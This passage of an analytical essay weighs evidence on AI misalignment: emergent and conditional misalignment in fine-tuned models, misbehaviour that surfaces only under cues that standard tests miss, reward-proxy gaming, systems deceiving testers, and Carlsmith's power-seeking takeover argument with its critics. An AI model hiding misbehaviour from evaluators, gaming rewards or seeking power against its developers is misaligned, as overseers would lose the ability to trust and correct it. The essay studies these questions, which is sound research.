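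In control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a security class. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so, but didn't become broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues infer that the effect depends on the apparent intent behind the examples, and not only on their content.

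Other researchers have found the effect with different data and different models. Betley and colleagues cite work in which models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment scores fell in all four large models tested, two from OpenAI and two from the Qwen family, after fine-tuning on insecure code. The test used 30 answers to each of the eight questions.

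The effect also depends on ability. It was nearly absent in weaker recent models, but appeared in about 20% of answers from GPT-4o and about 50% from the newer GPT-4.1. If greater intelligence reliably made models kinder, we might have expected the stronger model to resist bad training better. But a few models from one company can't establish a general trend, and a more capable model may just generalize further from whatever it learns, including good examples.

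### Behaviour and final goals

None of this shows that the models acquired bad final goals. Betley and colleagues describe the harmful behaviour as diffuse and "non-goal-directed". They distinguish it from goal misgeneralization, in which a system consistently pursues a goal that was rewarded in training but that its developers didn't intend. A model that recommends a hitman in one answer hasn't tried to get anyone killed, and it may give sensible advice when asked again. The researchers caution that their test questions may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice.

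They also discuss a group that looked inside the models and found a feature it associated with a "toxic persona". Training on insecure code strengthened this feature, which then became active in response to questions that had nothing to do with code. This suggests that the model had learned to answer as a certain type of character would. A character could have goals, but a model that switches characters from one question to the next doesn't have the kind of stable final goal that catastrophe arguments usually assume. A commenter on Belrose's post makes a related point about orthogonality. Possible minds include some with drifting goals and some with no goals, so the thesis gives us no reason to expect a trained system to have a fixed goal.

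The experiments still weaken one part of the optimist's case. The researchers trained a model to write insecure code and were surprised that its behavior changed in other ways too. If experts can't predict what a few thousand examples will do, developers may not get what they aim for. The team also found the effect in a Qwen model that had been trained to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant. So the effect doesn't depend on the later training that makes models helpful, and the human text that Belrose and Heylighen find reassuring may be enough to supply the malicious character.

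But an optimist can use the same findings to argue that, if a model's good and bad behaviours are linked, a modest amount of good training might improve its character as a whole. The control with the security class fits this, since an innocent reason for writing the code was apparently enough to prevent the damage. Betley and colleagues also cite a study in which the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the coding examples were insecure, and further training on a small number of harmless examples greatly reduced it. Real training data is mostly harmless and developers correct their models, so these results would be very encouraging if they held generally.

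### Misalignment that standard tests miss

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that they don't. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on various mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the usual eight questions both on their own, which is the standard test, and with an added instruction to write the answer as text inside Python code, a format that resembles the insecure examples. The percentages are the shares of answers that were misaligned.

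| Model | Insecure code in the mixture | Standard test | With the coding instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Models showed some misalignment under the coding instruction even when only 5% of the examples were insecure.

The cue doesn't have to involve code. In another experiment, the team trained models on normal recipes mixed with fish recipes that contained poison. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip. Testing the model only on the ordinary questions would have missed this behavior.

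Correcting the model afterwards had the same weakness. After the team fine-tuned models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation, the models could do well on the standard questions and still give misaligned answers when a prompt contained cues related to code. GPT-4.1 trained on the security-class control data also became misaligned when the question mentioned an educational purpose, which the original experiment had missed.

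The team also tested inoculation prompting, in which the training examples include a statement that makes the bad behaviour acceptable, such as a note that cheating on a coding task is allowed. This is meant to stop the model from learning to cheat without permission. The method prevented misalignment on the standard questions, but the added statement triggered it, as did harmless statements of a similar form, even some with the opposite meaning. The problem shrank but didn't disappear when the model learned from its own outputs or from examples that included reasoning.

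These results affect how much we can learn from a developer's own alignment assessments. Dubiński and colleagues note that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training its production models. They also cite MacDiarmid and colleagues, who in 2025 found context-dependent misalignment in a model that had been further trained from human feedback. A clean assessment shows that a model behaves well on the kinds of prompts the testers tried.

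We can put a rough number on this. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden problem like GPT-4o's in the table. The tester asks 100 standard questions and gets no misaligned answers. Even if the rate with the problem were as high as 0.4%, a model with the problem would produce a clean result with probability

0.996^100 ≈ 67%

A model without the problem always produces one, so the probability of a hidden problem falls only to

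(0.5 × 0.67) / (0.5 × 0.67 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 40%

A model that gives misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with the coding instruction would have practically no chance of answering 100 such questions without giving one, so a clean result would be excellent evidence against such misalignment. Testing can therefore work very well if the tester tries the right cue, and developers have an advantage because they can search their training data for likely cues.

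The team warns that its experiments are small and artificial. They deliberately added the bad examples and used supervised fine-tuning, whereas much of the concern about production models involves reinforcement learning. Developers still have good reason to use the fixes, because they reduced the rate of bad behaviour when the cues were present.

### How solid is the evidence?

Some researchers doubt that emergent misalignment is as robust as it first seemed. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes experiments in which a handful of good examples appeared to erase the misalignment almost at once. Such rapid realignment would have supported optimism about training, but most of the apparent effect came from the length of the replies in the training data. When the lengths were comparable, further training could misalign the models, realign them, and misalign them again.

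This weakens the case that the models had acquired bad final goals. We would expect an agent that wanted to harm people to still want to when the typical length of a reply changed. But the finding doesn't support benevolent final goals either, because if a model's good behaviour depends on equally superficial features of its training, that behaviour is poor evidence of what the model would do in a very different situation.

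Measurement is another problem. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the usual score changes substantially when a different model judges the same answers, and that it doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. A model that has become worse at everything may give dangerous medical advice because it is incompetent. Lost ability probably doesn't explain the result of the fish experiment, because that model did as well as the original on a test of truthfulness. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* introduces a benchmark that compares each harmful set of training examples with a matched harmless one and reports capability separately.

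Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tested whether a model could learn the narrow task without the broad effects. They varied the training schedule and looked for versions that learned the task at least as well while remaining better aligned overall, but they found no strong examples. This counts against the hope that developers can confine the effects of bad data with a simple change to the training schedule. However, a model's internal activity on a set of questions before fine-tuning partly predicted how aligned its answers to them would be afterwards. If this also works for other models and data, developers could anticipate some failures before fine-tuning.

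### What should an optimist conclude?

The answer depends on which part of the process the optimist trusts. An optimist who relies on models' good behavior in standard tests should become less confident, since Dubiński and colleagues produced models that behave well in those tests and badly outside them. Because their result concerns how training and testing work, it is an undercutting defeater of a kind that weak orthogonality could not provide. It is only a partial defeater, because better tests did expose the problem.

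The experiments do less to undermine confidence that rests on developers choosing good data. The harmful behaviour in these experiments came from harmful examples, and models trained on secure code or given no extra training behaved well. The remaining worry is that developers can't check everything in an enormous dataset, and a small share of bad examples may be enough to make a model behave harmfully under certain conditions.

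These experiments don't fully support the pessimists either. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that a superintelligence will have stable preferences that lead it to kill everyone. The models described here gave bad answers inconsistently, in response to particular cues, and researchers could often change their behaviour with a few thousand examples. An experiment that supported the prediction would have to show a system pursuing the same unwanted goal across many unfamiliar situations, after developers had seriously tried to train it not to. Equally strong evidence for optimism would have to show good behaviour persisting in situations that the training data didn't cover and the testers hadn't anticipated.

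## Carlsmith's argument, which does without the premise

Training matters to a catastrophe argument because it affects how likely a capable machine is to have bad goals. In *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) tries to estimate that likelihood, along with the likelihood of everything else a catastrophe would require. His argument has six premises, none of which is the orthogonality thesis.

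The argument is about what Carlsmith calls APS systems. These have *advanced* capabilities, meaning they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out *plans* in pursuit of objectives. They are also *strategically aware*, in that the models they plan with represent fairly accurately what they could do with power over people. Each premise covers the period up to 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

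| Premise | Carlsmith's probability (2021) |
| --- | --- |
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will, but that are at least superficially attractive to deploy | 40% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
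| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, which drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity | 95% |

Multiplying the six figures gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

Carlsmith made these estimates in April 2021. In May 2022 he added in a note that his overall figure had risen to more than 10%. AI has advanced a great deal since then, which is most directly relevant to premise 1.

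Carlsmith asks readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". When he tried low and high values for the premises, their product ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. He regards the product as a lower bound, because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if one of the premises were false. For example, people might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives in premise 2.

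### What premise 3 is about

Carlsmith calls behaviour misaligned if the designers didn't intend it and it results from a problem with the system's objectives. A trading program that loses money because it misjudges a share price is incompetent, not misaligned. Not all misaligned behaviour threatens humanity, and Premise 3 concerns systems that would try to gain power over people. An AI in charge of an electrical grid may do serious harm if it supplies only one of two towns during a storm, but it isn't trying to gain that kind of power.

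Carlsmith gives two main reasons for taking the premise seriously. First, developers often reward something that only approximates what they want. For example, human ratings taught an AI to move its hand so that it only looked as if it was grasping an object. Second, even a perfect reward may not become the system's goal. If a green arrow marks the exit in every training maze, the system may learn to look for green arrows, and will then head for the arrow even when it is somewhere else.

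Like Bostrom, Carlsmith separates understanding what people want from wanting it. A sophisticated AI trained to obtain bananas might behave well whenever people gave it bananas for doing so, and still care only about bananas.

He nevertheless goes no higher than 40%, because developers only have to prevent power-seeking in the situations a system will meet, and training strongly against visible power-seeking might do much to prevent it. He also expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems unless a system deceives its testers, and he is unsure how often systems would succeed in deceiving people who are watching for it.

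### Where Carlsmith mentions orthogonality

Carlsmith discusses orthogonality in a footnote to his discussion of premise 6. Someone might expect all or most intelligent systems to converge on similar objectives, perhaps because those objectives are "intrinsically right", and so be hopeful about a future run by AI. Carlsmith points out that this optimist could accept Bostrom's thesis, which only concerns what is possible in principle. Intelligence and goals could still be strongly correlated in practice, a point Carlsmith first heard from the philosopher David Chalmers.

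Other writers cite the thesis against optimists, but Carlsmith warns in a footnote that it doesn't refute the optimist he is answering. His own reply uses a chess example. He argues that if people programmed a sophisticated AI to try to lose at chess, it would not begin to see the rightness of winning, or of reducing poverty, as it became more intelligent. This claim goes beyond weak orthogonality because it is a prediction about what such a machine would do.

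He finds some other reasons for convergence harder to assess, such as the possibility that intelligent agents would all find it worthwhile to cooperate. But he thinks it would be unwise to depend on this if the AI systems were much more powerful than people.

### Why premise 3 implies weak orthogonality

Suppose that no agent as capable as an APS system could have bad goals. There would then be no dangerous systems for premise 3 to describe as easier to build. The premise would have a probability of zero, and so would the product:

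0.65 × 0.80 × 0 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0

Carlsmith's argument therefore needs weak orthogonality, even though he doesn't list it as a premise. Bostrom's claim that simple goals are easier to build in also depends on weak orthogonality without stating it.

"Misaligned" means unintended, so even a benevolent machine might be misaligned. It might take over, against its designers' intentions, because it thought it could look after people better than they could look after themselves. Someone who believes that every brilliant machine must be benevolent could therefore accept premise 3. They would then probably reject premise 6, since rule by a kind and competent machine might not be a catastrophe. This may be why Carlsmith discusses convergence under premise 6. The product of the probabilities would remain close to zero, so the whole argument still depends on bad goals being possible.

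For Carlsmith's argument, harmful goals need to be possible only in systems with APS abilities. A system that outperformed every human at persuasion and strategy could be very dangerous without being superintelligent. Someone could therefore believe that superintelligence guarantees benevolence and still accept Carlsmith's argument about less capable machines.

Adding weak orthogonality to the list would not make the argument stronger. If we put it last, its probability given the other six premises would be 100%, and multiplying by 100% changes nothing. If we put it first, we would have to adjust premise 3. Let W be the claim that bad goals are possible, and suppose someone gives W an 80% chance. Ignoring the case of the benevolent usurper, their estimate for premise 3 is

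Pr(premise 3) = Pr(W) × Pr(premise 3 | W)

If they agree with Carlsmith's 40% for premise 3, they must think it 50% likely given W, because 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The product is the same as before.

Listing the extra premise could even make the estimate too low. Carlsmith warns that people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each added premise lowers the total. Someone who multiplied his 5% by an 80% chance that bad goals are possible would get 4%, but would have counted the same doubt twice. To check for such biases, Carlsmith also tried a version with only three premises, which he put at 65%, 35% and 20%. The result was again about 5%, although he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

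### Where people disagree about the argument

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad restates Carlsmith's six premises and disputes the support for premises 3 and 4. He doesn't deny that a highly intelligent agent could have bad goals, but he asks how bad they would have to be to lead to catastrophe. He points out that a system would count as misaligned even if it only placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. A catastrophe requires a system that cares so little about people, or so much about something else, that it would be willing to disempower all of humanity.

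Thorstad also distinguishes between power being useful to an agent and the agent pursuing it whatever else it had to sacrifice. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Carlsmith had considered a similar objection and replied that few people try to start a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque.

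The two examples are compatible, because collecting the cheque hurts nobody. Carlsmith's example shows that people want power when they have to give up little to get it, while Thorstad's shows that their other values limit what they will do for it. We therefore need to know whether the machines people build will have similar limits, and weak orthogonality implies only that a machine without them is possible.

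Professional forecasters also disagree with Carlsmith mainly about other things. His 2023 *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* reports estimates that the forecasting company Good Judgment collected from superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. Their median probabilities for the first three premises were 80%, 90% and 58%, all higher than Carlsmith's. For the last three, their medians were 25%, 5% and 40%, all much lower than his.

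Multiplying the first three figures gives about 42% for the superforecasters and 21% for Carlsmith. Multiplying the last three gives 0.5% for the superforecasters and 25% for Carlsmith. The superforecasters therefore gave the first half of the argument about twice the probability that Carlsmith did, but they thought catastrophe was about fifty times less likely to follow.

The superforecasters' direct estimate for the whole argument was 1%, although their six medians multiply to only about 0.2%. Carlsmith did not move far towards their view, because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him and he was unsure how much weight to give their record when the questions concerned such distant events. He also thought premise 6 was largely a matter of ethics. But someone who considers dangerous AI goals fairly likely can still consider catastrophe unlikely, and weak orthogonality has no bearing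 on that disagreement.

### Other versions of the argument

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), like Carlsmith, does not list orthogonality as a premise. Its argument has four steps: some AI systems will be capable enough to pose an existential risk, some capable systems will develop goals that conflict with human ones, some of those systems will seek power, and humanity will lose control as a result. The second step again implies that bad goals are possible.

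Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, organize their version around four questions: why AI might seek power, why it might succeed, why this might be catastrophic, and why anyone would deploy such a system. They answer all four before they mention orthogonality, which they use to answer the objection that AI's motives may come to resemble ours as it reaches human levels of ability. They answer a second objection, that people control how they build AI, with evidence about training. In one example, an AI learned to collect shields in a game with monsters and kept collecting them when there were no monsters left.

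This division of labour seems right, since people who trust the builders can accept orthogonality. Bales and colleagues say the case for dangerous power-seeking relies on orthogonality, while Carlsmith doesn't list it as a premise. The difference is mostly in presentation. Under the removal test, a reply to an objection counts as a step, so orthogonality is part of Bales and colleagues' argument.

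Bales and colleagues also discuss a reason to doubt that the thesis is relevant. Safety depends on the goals that future systems will have, whatever is true of goals in general, and people's intentions, technical limits and training methods will constrain those goals. They conclude that people who make arguments about power-seeking should pay more attention to the goals that AI systems are likely to have. If there are strong reasons to think these goals will be more or less arbitrary, they want somebody to state those reasons more clearly.

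Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, reconstructs the argument in order to look for gaps in it. Her version has three parts:

- Superhuman AI systems are likely to be goal-directed.
- If people build such systems, the outcomes the systems want will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe.
- If most of them have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad.

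The second part includes the word "probably", so a claim of mere possibility could not replace it. One reason Grace gives for it is that bad goals can be useful for a while. A company might profit from an AI whose only goal is to maximize the company's revenue, until the AI becomes powerful enough to pursue that goal in ways that blatantly harm society.

Grace's main doubt about the second part is about how much an AI's values would differ from ours. People's values differ from one another, and a machine whose values differed from ours by a similar amount might be no worse than another person. So showing that developers can't align AI perfectly isn't enough. We also need to know how much its values will differ from ours and whether that is too much, and Grace says nobody knows how much is too much.

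She compares values with faces. Somebody might call faces "fragile" because a face without a nose looks badly wrong, but programs that learn from photographs almost never leave out the nose. If AI learns human values as well as it learns faces, it may come close enough. But she allows that training might accidentally produce a system that only pretends to have the values its developers want, and whose real values could be almost anything.

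The comparison helps to counter the idea that any small error would be disastrous, but it helps less in predicting what an AI will want, because a program can draw faces perfectly without caring about them.

### Essential but insufficient

Garfinkel complained that orthogonality is far from enough to establish a high level of risk. One reader replied that it is still essential, along with instrumental convergence and eventual fast progress in AI. An argument would also have to show that the goals developers produce are the kind that lead to power-seeking. The reader compared the classic arguments to the early stages of a science, when researchers have only a vague picture and fill in the details later. The mistake was to treat that vague picture as the whole argument.

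This is a good reply if "essential" means only that the conclusion couldn't be true if the premise were false. But in that sense, any argument requires everything its conclusion implies. Suppose an analyst predicts from the polls that a candidate will win an election. The prediction requires that the candidate is old enough to stand, but nobody would normally list her age as a reason to expect her to win.

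Weak orthogonality is useful when someone claims that bad goals are impossible, but it doesn't show that they are likely. It is like a candidate's birth certificate, which matters if a rival claims that she is too young to run but doesn't make anyone more likely to vote for her. Carlsmith's estimates are like the polls, because they address likelihood.

The reply is less convincing if it means that every argument needs Bostrom's full thesis. Carlsmith's argument requires bad goals to be possible for the kinds of systems people might build, and it could succeed even if most other combinations of intelligence and goals were impossible.

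### An illustrative calculation

We can work out how much accepting weak orthogonality should change someone's expectations. The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Let n be a person's credence that a superintelligence must be benevolent, and let q be the chance that it has bad goals if it need not be. The person's total chance of bad goals is

Pr(bad goals) = (1 − n) × q

Suppose the person starts with n at 0.7, then accepts weak orthogonality with a little doubt, so n falls to 0.02. If q is 0.5, the chance of bad goals rises from 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% to 0.98 × 0.5 = 49%. If q is 0.01, it rises from 0.3% to 0.98%. The table also includes someone who hardly believed in guaranteed benevolence to begin with.

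| n at first | q | Chance of bad goals at first | Chance once n is 0.02 | Increase in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 15% | 49% | 34 |
| 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.3% | 0.98% | 0.68 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 47.5% | 49% | 1.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.95% | 0.98% | 0.03 |

The increase is (n before − n after) × q. Since n can fall by at most 1, the increase can't exceed q. For the person who starts at 0.7, the chance of bad goals roughly triples whatever q is, but it remains small if q is very small.

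The increase also depends on where n starts, so the same premise can seem important to one reader and useless to another.

The calculation treats q as fixed while n changes. That is correct if the person learns only that bad goals are possible, but if they are convinced by an argument that also makes claims about training, they may have to revise q too. The calculation also gives the chance of bad goals, which is higher than the chance of catastrophe because a machine with bad goals might never gain enough power to do serious damage.

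### The appeal to high stakes

Someone could accept all of this and reply that q doesn't need to be large. Bales and colleagues report that some theorists consider an AI catastrophe unlikely but take it seriously because people should understand and reduce even small chances of disaster. Suppose that a superintelligence with bad goals would certainly kill all eight billion people alive. With q at 0.01 and n at 0.02, the expected number of deaths is

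0.0098 × 8 billion ≈ 78 million

A danger of that size would justify serious concern. But its size depends on q being 0.01, and weak orthogonality doesn't set a lower limit for q. Bad goals would still be possible if q were one in a trillion, and the expected number of deaths would then be less than 0.01.

Appealing to stakes without probabilities also supports opposite policies. A superintelligence might kill everyone, but it might also prevent another disaster that would. Yudkowsky compared such risks in 1999, when he argued for building AI before people destroyed themselves in a nanotechnology war. If possibility alone were enough, the chance of disaster would justify stopping AI development and the chance of rescue would justify hurrying it. We can only choose between these policies by asking how likely each outcome is.

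A more careful appeal to high stakes starts from how little anyone knows about q. Nobody yet has the excellent evidence about how future systems will be trained and tested that they would need to be sure q is below one in a trillion. Until someone has that evidence, it seems reasonable to take the danger seriously. Weak orthogonality contributes modestly to this argument, because it means an optimist can't claim extreme confidence just because the machine will be intelligent. But the argument also requires that the other grounds for extreme confidence be weak, and whether they are depends on evidence about training.

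Many people would consider a 5% chance of permanently losing control of the future very serious, and many would say the same of the superforecasters' 1%. Carlsmith's argument therefore doesn't need extreme stakes to make up for a tiny probability. Both figures are rough judgements that could be badly wrong, but they are at least estimates of how likely catastrophe is.

How large q has to be also depends on what someone proposes to do. If the chance of human extinction is 1%, a safety measure that reduces it by a tenth would save eight million of the people now alive in expectation, and could be worthwhile even if it were very expensive. If the chance is one in a billion, the same measure would save less than one life in expectation, and the money would probably do more good elsewhere.
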